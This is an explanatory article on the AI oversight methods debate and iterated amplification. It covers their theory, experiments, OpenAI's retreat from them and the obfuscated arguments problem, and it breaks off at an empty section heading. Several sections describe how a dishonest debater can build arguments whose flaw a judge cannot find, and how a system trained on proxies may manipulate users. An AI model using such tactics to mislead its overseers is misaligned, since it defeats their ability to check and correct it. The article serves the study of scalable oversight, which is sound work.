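# OpenAI's retreat from debate and iterated amplification, and what became of both elsewhere

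## How debate and iterated amplification were meant to work

Debate and iterated amplification are two methods for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot check by themselves. Researchers at OpenAI published both in 2018. In debate, two AI systems argue over a question, a judge decides which is right, and the systems learn from winning and losing. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of an AI model, the model learns to imitate the person and the copies working together, and the process repeats with the improved model. OpenAI's work under both names faded around 2020 and 2021, as the people who led it left. Researchers at Google DeepMind, the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and several universities then took up debate.

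### When people cannot tell good work from bad

Developers need a way to score what a machine-learning system does in order to train it. In Go, the rules determine the score, but for most other tasks people have to provide it, either by demonstrating the task for the system to copy or by saying which of two attempts they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to these preferences and then train the system to earn a high reward from it.

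*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks where neither human judgment nor measured outcomes work as a training signal. One example is choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A person's quick judgment may be far from the best one, and waiting to see how the finished system performs would delay new data by ten years. Developers in this position tend to use a proxy that tracks the real goal fairly well, such as users' reported satisfaction. An AI system trained hard on the proxy may then learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

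In an April 2019 talk, *Safety at OpenAI*, Geoffrey Irving, the OpenAI researcher who came up with debate, plotted the reward a human supervisor would assign against the reward the system deserves. He suggested that the two might diverge once the system passes human level, and proposed having AI systems help with the supervision. In a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), he called this aim "scalability" and described amplification as OpenAI's first technique for it and debate as a version of amplification. The usual term today is scalable oversight, meaning ways of giving correct feedback to an AI system on tasks its supervisors cannot judge unaided.

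### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described a game for two AI systems and a judge, who is a person or a weaker model. Both systems see a question, and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge, who might be told to pick the side that said the most useful true thing, reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

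The two debaters can be copies of one model that improves by playing against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did at Go and chess. Developers can train another model to predict human verdicts and let it score most of the debates. Irving and colleagues expected this judge model to need less data than the debaters because they assumed that judging a debate is easier than conducting one. After training, the system can skip the debate and give its opening answer, which by then should be the one it could best defend.

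"AI safety via debate" uses the running example of where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge begins to favour it. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bali wins.

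The full case for Bali, including comparisons of beaches and of February temperatures, would be an enormous tree of points, replies and replies to replies, and the debate followed only one branch of it. That is enough if both sides play well, because a strong opponent attacks where the case is weakest, and an answer that survives there would have survived elsewhere. The same reasoning explains two rules that would look odd in a human conversation. First, a debater who switches answers loses. If Alice had abandoned Alaska for Hawaii, Bob should have won at once, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska. Second, one refuted point is enough to lose, whereas in competitive debating speakers lose marks for leaving any of their opponent's arguments unanswered.

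All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, the opponent can win by refuting a false answer, so a debater does best by being honest. They hoped that honest play would then be the game's equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing strategy, and that ordinary training would get close to it and stay there, but they had no proof of this. They could imagine training cycling instead, with both debaters becoming honest and forgetting how to expose lies for lack of practice, until one starts lying again and wins for a while. They thought experiments were needed to find out whether the central claim is true in a given setting.

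### What a weak judge could settle in theory

The best argument for the hope came from complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory it takes to solve them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such an algorithm can answer questions in the class P on its own. If an AI system proposes a solution and H only has to check it, the two can also solve problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check even when they are slow to find, as with a large sudoku.

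When there is an opponent, the first debater makes a statement x and the second replies with y. The answer to question q is yes if some x exists that H accepts whatever y the opponent picks (in symbols, ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)). As far as anyone knows, this class of problems is larger again, and each extra round enlarges it further. When the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class becomes PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal debaters reach the right answer.

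One of their illustrations is counting prime numbers. Six primes lie below 16, but suppose Alice says seven. She must split her count between the lower half of the range, which holds four primes, and the upper half, which holds two, so she has to lie about at least one of them. Say she claims three for the upper half. Bob points to that half, and after three more splits she is left claiming that a single number, say 15, is prime. The judge checks only that claim. For the range below 2 to the power of 100, the same procedure takes a hundred splits, while checking the candidates one by one would take 2 to the power of 100 tests. Alice can win only by giving the true count at the start.

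The example's weakness is that Bob can point to the correct half only if he knows the true count in each. The theorem ensures this by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. It also assumes a judge who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues acknowledged this and described the complexity results as analogies, useful for showing that the supervision itself need not be what limits a system. Five years later, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) revisited the assumption about computing power in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They wrote that the original framework required the honest side to be able to simulate deterministic AI systems for an exponential number of steps, and they designed protocols in which a polynomial number suffices. By then, OpenAI's experiments with human debaters had run into a related difficulty called the obfuscated argument,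 a long argument for a false conclusion that contains a flaw neither debater can locate.

The 2018 paper leaves another gap open. Halving works for a process in which each step determines the next. If the process involves chance, a dishonest debater can choose the outcomes of random events so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely improbable. This is a serious restriction because much reasoning about the real world is statistical.

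### Debates over a hidden picture

Language models in 2018 could not debate in English, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images. Because they also had no debaters more intelligent than the judge, they gave the debaters extra knowledge as a substitute for extra ability, letting them see a picture that the judge could not.

The pictures came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier trained to name a digit from six random non-black pixels, which it did correctly 59.4% of the time. A second judge, given four pixels, was right 48.2% of the time. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had its six or four. They could choose which pixels to show but could not misreport them. A search procedure, rather than a trained network, picked each pixel after trying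 10,000 continuations against the judge.

In the main version, the liar had to name its false digit before the first move. The researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies, averaging over three runs per lie, and counted the image as a win for honesty only if the honest side beat all nine. In a harder version, the liar did not have to name a digit and won if the judge guessed any wrong one.

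| Pixels the judge sees | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar does not commit | Debate, liar commits in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate helped in every case, and commitment accounted for much of the gain. Once the dishonest debater has committed to a false digit, the honest one can choose pixels that count against that digit. The lies that succeeded were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because the debaters could reveal only non-black pixels and so could not point to an empty patch where an 8 would have a stroke.

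It is doubtful how far this carries over to arguments in words. The judge can trust a pixel completely, which is true of few statements in a real dispute. The judge also never changed, and the search procedure had full access to it, so the result reflects near-perfect play in a very small game.

People at OpenAI also played a version by hand. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge does not. The players may claim anything they like and draw rectangles to show where they mean, and each may reveal one pixel per game. Alice says truthfully that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, arguing for a dog, says that it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and Bob has to invent something further. The honest player usually won, though the games were informal and no scores were recorded.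 In OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post that accompanied the paper, Amodei and Irving added that they usually had to limit how fast the judge could ask questions, because people find it hard to make up a detailed lie on the spot, though a machine might not. They also conceded that debate takes more computation than training a system to answer directly, so developers could end up preferring a less safe method that takes less computation.

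### Iterated amplification

Amplification is the older idea. Irving and colleagues wrote that they found debate while trying to understand amplification better, and Paul Christiano, who devised amplification, is an author of both 2018 papers. Amplification relies on task decomposition, splitting a hard question into easier ones and combining their answers. In OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), Christiano and Amodei used the example of defending a computer network. No one can oversee every detail of that job, but a person can split it into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and the ways the two might interact. Once the job has been split far enough, a person can tell whether a particular line in a log file looks suspicious.

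The training loop begins with the amplify step. A person, H, receives a question, may put sub-questions to several copies of the current model, X, and uses any replies to write an answer. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for this combination of H and the copies. In the distil step, X learns to produce the combination's answers alone and in one go. The loop then repeats with the improved X.

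At the start, the model X answers at random, so the human H does all the work and can answer only easy questions. Once X has learned to answer those reliably, H can use its answers to handle slightly harder questions, which X then learns too. H working with copies of X stays slightly more capable than X alone, so X can keep learning, even if ten copies directed by H do only 10% better than one. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate how H chooses sub-questions and combines the answers, and it generates most of the training data.

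Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, applied this process to the holiday question in an April 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on his AI safety podcast, AXRP. If you could hand parts of the question to copies of yourself, one could look up what flights cost, another could compare climates and another could read the travel restrictions, and you would choose a destination from their reports. Amplification approximates this with a model. First the model learns to imitate you doing the small jobs. You then answer the whole question with the model's help, and further training produces a model that imitates you and your helpers as a team. Each repetition gives a model that stands in for a deeper tree of helpers, each with helpers of their own. Christiano calls the ideal that this process approaches HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH".

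Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five artificial problems. No person took part. A hand-written program played H and did the splitting.

| Task | Question | How the program split it | Times the researchers called the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item land after many repeats of the same shuffle? | Follow it through half the repeats, then through the other half | 7,000 |
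| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined through other variables? | Look up the definition, then evaluate the variables in it | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern with blanks? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the cluster that contains a given point? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask again from there | 20,000 |
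| Shortest path | How many steps separate two points in a network? | Find the first point on the route, ask for the distance from there and add one | 24,000 |

The model learned all five tasks. Compared with a model trained directly on correct answers, it needed at worst modestly more training steps and about twice the computation per question. The goal was to match that model, since amplification never saw correct answers to the harder questions. The difference in outside help was more striking. Direct training took tens of millions of correct examples, more than human experts could provide, while amplification made at most 24,000 calls per task to the program that split up the questions.

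These problems were designed to split cleanly, however, and Christiano and colleagues said their experiments gave no evidence about whether people can split interesting real questions. They sketched how it might work for the transit system, dividing the question into usefulness, cost and risk, and each of those into smaller tasks such as walking through particular routes or estimating the disruption from building work. Somebody still has to decide how to weigh a cheaper fare against a longer wait. They hoped X would learn to make such value judgements by watching how H combined the answers.

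### How the two methods are related

In Barnes's description, debate and amplification work on the same tree of questions and sub-questions. Amplification trains a model to imitate the whole tree, built up layer by layer. Debate assumes two models that have already learned the tree, and has them follow one path down to a claim that a person can check. If one debater chooses the path to look for a flaw and finds none, the judge has some evidence that the unvisited branches are sound too.

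Complexity theory also connects the two methods. One standard description of the class PSPACE is the problems that adversarial games of polynomial length can decide, which fits debate. Another is the problems that recursion of polynomial depth can solve, which fits amplification. Irving and colleagues also roughly matched amplification's answering component to the first debater, the component that asks sub-questions to the opposing debater, and the component that combines the replies to the judge.

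Debate and amplification differ most in how they produce sub-questions. In amplification, the questioner learns to copy the sub-questions people ask, while in debate the opposing debater learns whatever wins and may find objections that no person would have thought of. This makes short debates more powerful than shallow decompositions. For example, a two-move debate can find the best of a thousand destinations if the judge can compare any pair, because an opponent who knows of a better place will name it. An amplification tree that compares destinations two at a time needs about ten layers. However, Irving noted in his 2019 talk that amplification by imitation alone stays closer to what people do, though he was unsure that it would be enough.

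Amplification and debate also differ in motive. In amplification, an independent copy answers each sub-question and has no stake in the larger one, whereas a debater answers questions about its own case and is trying to win. People hearing about debate for the first time often worry that it trains systems to be persuasive. In the interview, Barnes agreed that this is a real problem but thought better rules could fix much of what people first object to. One such rule lets a debater question a saved copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy does not know what the opponent has said since, so its answers reveal when the opponent has changed its story.

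### Human debaters in place of machines

Both methods fail if people do their part badly. A judge may believe whatever suits his prior opinions, or lose track of a long technical exchange. Machine-learning experiments of the time could not measure this, because the models could not argue in English. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) proposed experiments in which people play all three roles. Two debaters, one of them assigned to lie, would argue before a judge, and the experimenters would test whether the winning strategy is honest.

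Irving and Askell expected debate to remove biases and extend the judge's abilities, provided the judge was above some threshold of ability. Otherwise, they expected it to reward skilful manipulation. The threshold was an intuition, and they did not know which side of it people fall on. In a talk two months later, Irving guessed that humans are close to it, and gave this as a reason to look for ways to widen the margin. One possibility was to select and train exceptional judges. Irving and Askell had in mind psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting research, which found that some amateurs predict world events better than many professionals and that brief training improves almost anyone's forecasts.

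Designing a fair test of debate was difficult. The experimenters must know the true answer, but the judge must not be able to guess it. The debaters must know more than the judge, who still needs some facts to check. The dishonest debater must also lie well, because an honest side that wins when its opponent hesitates or blushes provides no evidence about debate between machines.

A few informal trials at OpenAI showed how much the outcome of a debate depends on its format. In the first, two people with expert knowledge debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, with little interaction. The layperson misunderstood the question and sided with the liar, and the honest debater didn't notice the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. In the second, about how fast quantum computers can solve a famous class of logic problems, the judge could ask questions throughout.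 That judge and several others who read the transcript afterwards all identified the honest side. Irving and Askell warned against treating the transcript as real data.

Proper experiments would have been a large undertaking. Irving and Askell could not rule out that aligning a very capable system would need thousands to tens of thousands of people, together making millions of short judgements, and they wanted social scientists to start well before the AI systems were ready. In OpenAI's announcement of the paper, they wrote that the company was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists to do it.

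## What happened at OpenAI by 2021, and four explanations of it

OpenAI ran the experiments that Irving and Askell had called for. Irving hired Beth Barnes to run debates between people, and the two worked on the first round with Christiano and Long Ouyang, according to *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano listed only themselves as researchers on the next round and thanked Irving, who had left OpenAI by then, for comments on their drafts.

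### Who left, and when

Irving led OpenAI's Reflection team and later the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind, according to LawZero's short biography, *Geoffrey Irving*. A diagram he drew in April 2019 showed Reflection as one of four safety groups. Its job was to learn what people want by asking them questions, and to arrive at answers they would still endorse after thinking them over. Christiano took over when Irving left, then left himself in early 2021.

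| Person | Part in the two methods | Left OpenAI | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Devised debate, led the Reflection team | Some time after April 2019 | DeepMind |
| Dario Amodei | Co-wrote both 2018 papers | Announced 29 December 2020 | Co-founded Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | Devised amplification, managed the team after Irving | End of January 2021 | Founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit |
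| Amanda Askell | Wrote with Irving on experiments with people | Around February 2021 | Anthropic |
| Beth Barnes | Ran the human debates | Date unknown | Later co-founded METR, which evaluates AI models |

Barnes probably stayed some months longer than Christiano. Filan (2021) published his interview with her about debate and amplification in April. According to METR's biography *Beth Barnes*, she checked OpenAI's code-writing models for misalignment before release, and the publication list *Elizabeth Barnes* includes the 2021 paper *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Filan (2024) said in his introduction to the podcast episode *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* that her work at OpenAI and DeepMind had included testing debate and evaluating new models.

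The largest group left at the end of 2020. That year the company had introduced GPT-3, then the most powerful language model, and launched its first commercial product, a service that gives customers access to its models. On 29 December OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving with a handful of colleagues to start a new project, which they had said would probably focus less on product development and more on research. In the same announcement, which did not mention debate or amplification, OpenAI gave Mira Murati joint responsibility for research, product and partnerships, and chief executive Sam Altman described the company's focus on safety research as stronger than ever.

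Jan Leike joined OpenAI early in 2021 and was running the alignment team by the end of April. He had spent four years at DeepMind working on RLHF and on recursive reward modelling, in which developers train models to help people evaluate other models (Filan 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*). Irving had listed recursive reward modelling in 2019 as a close relative of debate and amplification.

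OpenAI is not known to have announced that it had stopped working on either method. The closest known statement is *Our approach to alignment research*, which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu in August 2022, more than eighteen months after Christiano left. They still named debate and iterated amplification among the techniques they wanted to use, but wrote that their main direction was based on recursive reward modelling.

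### The reasons Christiano gave

In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session on 30 April and 1 May 2021, Christiano said he left OpenAI largely because he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work on alignment. He had always expected to return to such work and thought OpenAI was not the best place for it, for various reasons that he did not list. He would probably have gone sooner if Irving's departure had not left him managing the team.

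He was reluctant to speak for the others who had left, but acknowledged that the timing was not a complete coincidence. Many of the people he talked to at OpenAI had gone, so he gained less by staying and more by being free to talk to people outside. The departures had also led to what he called "safety-relevant shakeups" at the company, which made it feel like a good moment to change who managed his team. He added that this last reason might be a rationalisation.

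He gave much the same account in a later interview with TIME. His doctorate was in learning theory, and he had spent four years on experimental work largely because hardly anyone was doing it on alignment and he could help get it started. Several of his collaborators had moved to Anthropic, which affected the timing. He had also given some thought to policy, since he thought it useful to have people who were not seen as partisans of a lab. But his main reason was to return to theory.

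He did not describe his exit as a protest in either account. In April 2021 he still recommended OpenAI for applied alignment work, which aims to make current models behave as their developers intend, though he warned that he was less informed than he had been. He thought there was a reasonable chance that alignment would fail because developers did a poor job under pressure, and he saw strong applied teams as the best protection against that. He thought the same teams would also be needed to test and adopt big new ideas if alignment required them.

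### Four of seven

In 2022 Jacob Hilton, who then worked at OpenAI, disputed the claim that most of its alignment researchers had gone to Anthropic. Leaving aside interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks), the main alignment group at the time of the split was the Reflection team, since renamed the Alignment team. Of its seven members, four were still at OpenAI and none were at Anthropic. Altman and Murati had reviewed a draft, which is a reason for some caution, but Hilton also argued that OpenAI should put more of its effort into alignment.

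Nobody who replied disputed the figures. One commenter agreed that they were literally true but said they gave the wrong impression. As this commenter understood it, many people who had joined OpenAI because they cared about safety worked elsewhere in the company, often as engineers, and disagreed strongly with its leadership, mostly about safety. Amodei's departure led a good number of them to move to Anthropic and made others less hopeful about doing safety research at OpenAI. The commenter said this might be completely wrong.

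A second reply listed the senior people who had left. The team had lost its leader, Christiano. Dario Amodei, who had built and led several of the company's long-term safety teams, had gone to Anthropic, as had his sister Daniela Amodei, who had overseen safety and policy, Chris Olah, who ran interpretability, and Jack Clark, the policy director. The list's compiler had relied partly on LinkedIn profiles and warned that it was incomplete and tracked new hires less carefully. Hilton then edited his post to say that the count alone did not fully describe the split. He later regretted mentioning the split, since his point had been that OpenAI kept its capacity for alignment research.

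That narrower point seems right, but we can't learn much from it about debate and amplification. The count begins at the end of 2020, so it leaves out Irving. It also records only where people worked, and someone could stay on the Alignment team for years without working on debate again.

### The agendas left with their authors

By February 2021 OpenAI had lost all three people who wrote the debate paper and one of the two researchers on its latest debate experiments. Neither debate nor amplification was finished enough for a new team to simply apply. According to Hilton, OpenAI's leaders controlled staffing and resources but largely let researchers choose their particular research directions. A direction could therefore lapse after departures without anyone deciding to end it. By his account, much the same happened to interpretability. Several members of Olah's team stayed after he left,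 but most stopped working on the subject.

Irving's answer fits this explanation. When Filan (2022) began *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* by asking what had happened to debate, Irving, who was by then at DeepMind, said, "I'm still doing that stuff." He later became chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Reed introduced him on the 80,000 Hours podcast as co-founder of Resolution, a new organisation that works on aligning superintelligence.

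Amplification fits this explanation less well, because Christiano did not carry on with it in the same way. RLHF is also hard to reconcile with it. Christiano was one of RLHF's main architects too, yet it flourished at OpenAI after he left, and by August 2022 it was the company's main technique for aligning the language models it deployed. So losing an author was not enough to end a line of research there. In 2021, unlike debate, RLHF had customers who preferred models trained with it and a new head of alignment who had spent years working on it.

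### The research hit an obstacle

The 2018 case for debate depended on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often escape refutation by making an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw is very hard to locate. They had no fix and thought the problem might be an important limit on amplification as well as debate. If they were right, more experiments of the same kind would have achieved little until someone improved the theory.

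On this view, Christiano wanted to do theoretical work partly because of what the experiments had found. His answer to a reader who asked which work he was proudest of gives this some support. He named the practical development of RLHF and a theoretical sequence that ran through iterated amplification to "a clear picture of the limits of iterated amplification" and then to his current project. But he never said that obfuscated arguments were why he left, or why OpenAI did not continue, so the connection is an inference.

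Christiano still saw some value in the methods. When another reader asked for the best examples of safety research that had reduced the risk from AI, he imagined machine learning suddenly jumping to a dangerous level. He expected that developers would then use human feedback with the best evaluations they could find, and he thought the existing discussion of debate and amplification would help moderately in making those evaluations.

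Irving had known of a related difficulty since at least 2019. In one of his slides, Alice claims that there are no black swans because Bob would otherwise have found one. Bob's failure is good evidence only if he is very capable, and the judge may have no way of telling whether he is. Irving listed several partial remedies and left the general problem open, but he didn't take it as a reason to stop. Three years later he described debate as still in its early days, with most of the major uncertainties unresolved, partly because he had yet to build the full system. Someone at OpenAI could have taken the same view of obfuscated arguments and carried on, so that obstacle alone does not explain OpenAI's retreat.

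### The ideas stayed under other names

Irving has come close to arguing for this explanation, though he was not talking about OpenAI. He told Filan that debate "in the most general sense" is just the idea of models critiquing themselves. He was fairly confident that future systems would do this, but less sure about the details of the scheme around it. By his definition, OpenAI never stopped working on debate. In 2022, Leike, Schulman and Wu described an OpenAI model that wrote critical comments on its own output to help people find the flaws. They also described one that summarized chapters so that people could judge its summary of a whole book, which is close to how amplification splits a task.

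Some of the people were the same as well, since Schulman and Wu had both given Barnes and Christiano feedback or advice on their debate work. OpenAI's language research also grew partly out of the two methods. Irving recalled that he, Christiano and Amodei first turned to language models because they wanted to try safety techniques in which people and machines talk a problem through. They started with summarisation because they thought a person could check a summary against the article alone. Irving later decided this was wrong, since a good summary may have to explain jargon or convert a currency. If that is how the work began, the research OpenAI kept was groundwork for debate and amplification rather than a replacement for them.

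The broad definition includes too much, because almost any use of one model to check another would count as debate, and debate could then hardly disappear anywhere. The 2018 proposal was distinctive because it gave the opponent an incentive to expose falsehoods. A model can criticise an answer to help a human reader without facing an opponent that replies. OpenAI may well have kept this kind of criticism but dropped the contest between models, and the theoretical results from 2018 apply only to such a contest.

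### OpenAI's priorities changed

During 2020 OpenAI gained a commercial product, put research and product under one executive, and lost a group of senior people who wanted to do more research and less product development. Debate would not have been useful to customers soon, and it might have needed many human judges. The people best placed to argue for spending money on it were among those who left.

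The commenters who replied to Hilton hold a version of this view, at least about the departures. The best evidence for it in that discussion came from a former employee, who wrote that many safety-minded staff had objected to decisions that sped up AI development, and that this was ultimately related to many of the departures, though not directly to the writer's own. OpenAI gave a gentler version in its December 2020 statement, saying that those who left preferred research to products.

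People often cite Leike's resignation in May 2024 in support of this explanation. Fortune (2024) reported his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" over the past years, and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about core priorities. But he joined after the 2020 departures, so he could not have seen what caused them. His complaint is weak evidence about 2020, though it is good evidence about OpenAI in the years leading up to his resignation.

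A general loss of interest in safety also fits poorly with what OpenAI did next. It hired an experienced alignment researcher to replace Christiano, and Hilton estimated in 2022 that about 30 of its researchers worked on alignment and 100 on capabilities (one critic thought 30 was too high). It is more plausible that OpenAI favoured alignment research that also improved the models it sold. Leike, Schulman and Wu wrote that the commercial service was a very useful environment for alignment research, because customers brought a wide range of real tasks and said which answers they preferred. Debate had no comparable source of data in 2021.

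### What would tell the explanations apart

These explanations overlap, and each may be partly right. The most useful evidence would be the alignment team's plans for 2021, which are not public. If nobody proposed a third round of debate experiments, the authors' departure would be the natural explanation. If somebody did and the team judged obfuscated arguments too hard a problem, that problem mattered more. If managers refused to fund a proposal, that would suggest the company's priorities were the reason.

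The later careers of the people who left offer a rougher test. If the agendas simply moved with them, they should have continued the work elsewhere. Irving did and Christiano largely did not, so the explanation may differ between debate and amplification. If there was a serious technical obstacle, other groups that took up debate should have met it too, whatever their employers' priorities.

One could test whether the ideas survived under other names by looking in OpenAI's later systems for the methods' distinctive parts, which are an opponent with a reason to expose errors (debate) and repeated training on tasks that people and models had split up together (iterated amplification).

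Changed priorities are the hardest explanation to isolate. The best comparison would be a line of safety research at OpenAI that had no commercial use but kept its leader through 2021. Interpretability doesn't fit because it lost its leader at the same time as debate did. RLHF had both a commercial use and a new leader who already believed in it, so it is unclear from its success which of the two mattered.

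## The obfuscated arguments problem and the protocols proposed to solve it

The technical explanation for OpenAI's retreat is based on the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes and Christiano reported in December 2020, about a month before Christiano left. Researchers elsewhere have since worked on the problem, and their results help show how serious it was.

### Physics debates between people

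The debaters in these experiments argued over physics problems, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The judges knew too little physics to solve the problems themselves. Workers recruited online judged badly, apparently because they were inattentive or reasoned poorly, so the researchers then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. Because the wording of physics problems can be ambiguous, the researchers also let debaters ask someone who had not seen the debate what a problem meant.

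In a free-form text debate, a dishonest debater could dodge questions, distract from the weak parts of an argument, or change the meaning of a phrase partway through. Barnes and Christiano added rules to block these tricks.

The researchers gave the debate a fixed structure to counter evasion. Each debater lists claims that support their answer, and the opponent may object to any of them. The debate then restarts on one disputed claim, a step the researchers called recursing. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate. The debaters can also recurse on which answer a round's claims support, which lets an honest debater attack an argument whose claims are true but misleading.

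To keep debaters from changing what their statements meant, the researchers used cross-examination, in which a debater could question a saved copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. People can't be copied, so in one version for human debaters, a teammate who had read the debate only up to the disputed statement answered instead.

A dishonest debater could also stall by repeatedly raising the same question, so that the debate never reached a claim the judge could assess. Under the new rules, debaters give up a small part of their score to recurse, and the debate ends when neither is willing to do so.

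Barnes and Christiano also changed the scoring, because counting wins would reward exaggeration. Suppose an honest debater gives a claim a 98% chance of being true and a dishonest one gives it 99.99%. In 98 cases out of 100 the claim is true, and the dishonest debater would win by looking slightly more accurate. Under the new rule, the dishonest debater gains only a little in those cases and loses heavily in the other two.

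### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

One way of cheating still worked under all of these rules. Suppose a debater has to defend a false answer, F. He picks a related statement, A, that is about 50% likely to be true, and claims that A is true and that A implies F. If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first one is. Neither debater knows which. He can then split each claim in the same way, using a new statement that is also about 50% likely to be true. After ten rounds of splitting, the argument has 1,024 steps, exactly one of them is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

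Barnes and Christiano illustrated this by asking whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that no publicly known method can find in a reasonable time. Quick tests can still show that it is not prime. The honest debater reports the result of such a test and defends the test by claiming that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test correctly identifies non-prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. He chooses X so that, as far as either debater knows, the two claims are equally likely to be true.

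The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but cannot say which. If he could always tell, he could keep narrowing the range until he found a factor. The dishonest debater can likewise say he is sure the honest proof contains an error but does not know where. However far the debate goes, the judge ends up with one debater who vouches for a small claim and another who says it is probably right but might not be. Honest steps always hold up when the judge checks them, but dishonest steps almost always do too, so the judge could tell the two arguments apart reliably only by checking a great many steps. With the resources for that, the debaters could instead write out their entire proofs for a checker to read.

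Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would cause trouble. The honest debater might persuade the judge that factoring is much harder than checking a proof about a primality test, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is stronger evidence than failing to find a factor. They were more worried about the physics problems, where the two arguments had no such obvious difference. As far as they could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying, and finding the flaw seemed to require checking every claim.

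The honest arguments were long too. In two examples, the tree of claims had around 30 entries when less than half of it was filled in. The largest gap between the debaters' probabilities on the final claims was about 100% against 96%, so the judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater. The researchers thought this was probably too much to expect of a judge.

Their evidence consisted of worked examples. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. It was also less clear how useful the tactic was in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater had easier tricks. So the experiments showed that people who knew debate well could build such arguments, but didn't measure how often the arguments would win or whether a model would learn to make them.

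### Why it mattered for both methods

The theoretical results, PSPACE in 2018 and a larger class once the researchers added cross-examination, assumed unlimited computing power. In practice, researchers hoped that a trained model would have compact concepts of its own that would let it navigate an enormous argument and unpack only the parts the judge needed. Barnes and Christiano now called this hope overly optimistic. They wrote that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, we can trust only conclusions in MA.

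MA stands for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin can compute anything but may lie, and he gives Arthur a single written proof. Arthur has an ordinary computer and can toss coins. A problem is in MA if, when the answer is yes, some proof convinces Arthur with high probability, and when the answer is no, every proof fails with high probability. Arthur can't ask follow-up questions, so the whole proof must be short enough for him to read. For debate, this means giving up on trusting arguments that are too long for anyone to write down.

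An expert can often be justifiably 90% sure of something without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. The expert may rely on concepts the layperson lacks, or on intuition built from experience. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if checking steps at random would expose a flaw. This holds when the argument is short, or robust enough that only many flaws together could make its conclusion false. They believed that many important decisions lack such an argument.

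Amplification has no dishonest debater, but it has the same problem. The equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a task decomposition that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. The tree of sub-questions then produces a wrong answer, and without unpacking the whole tree, we can't always tell it from one that splits the question well and gets the right answer. More human help at the top doesn't fix this, because the error may be anywhere below.

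Barnes and Christiano thought researchers could either find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate flaws, or find grounds for trusting what a model has learned from data even where no one can verify it through debate. They had been exploring the second option through an approach called learning the prior, and thought machine-learning experiments or theory would probably suit it better than experiments with people. Obfuscation might also be something models can do well and people can't, in which case experiments with human debaters wouldn't reliably show how models would use it.

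This advice is consistent with OpenAI ending the human experiments, but not with it dropping the agenda. Barnes and Christiano recommended switching to machine-learning experiments, which OpenAI was well placed to run because it had GPT-3.

### Writing out the whole argument

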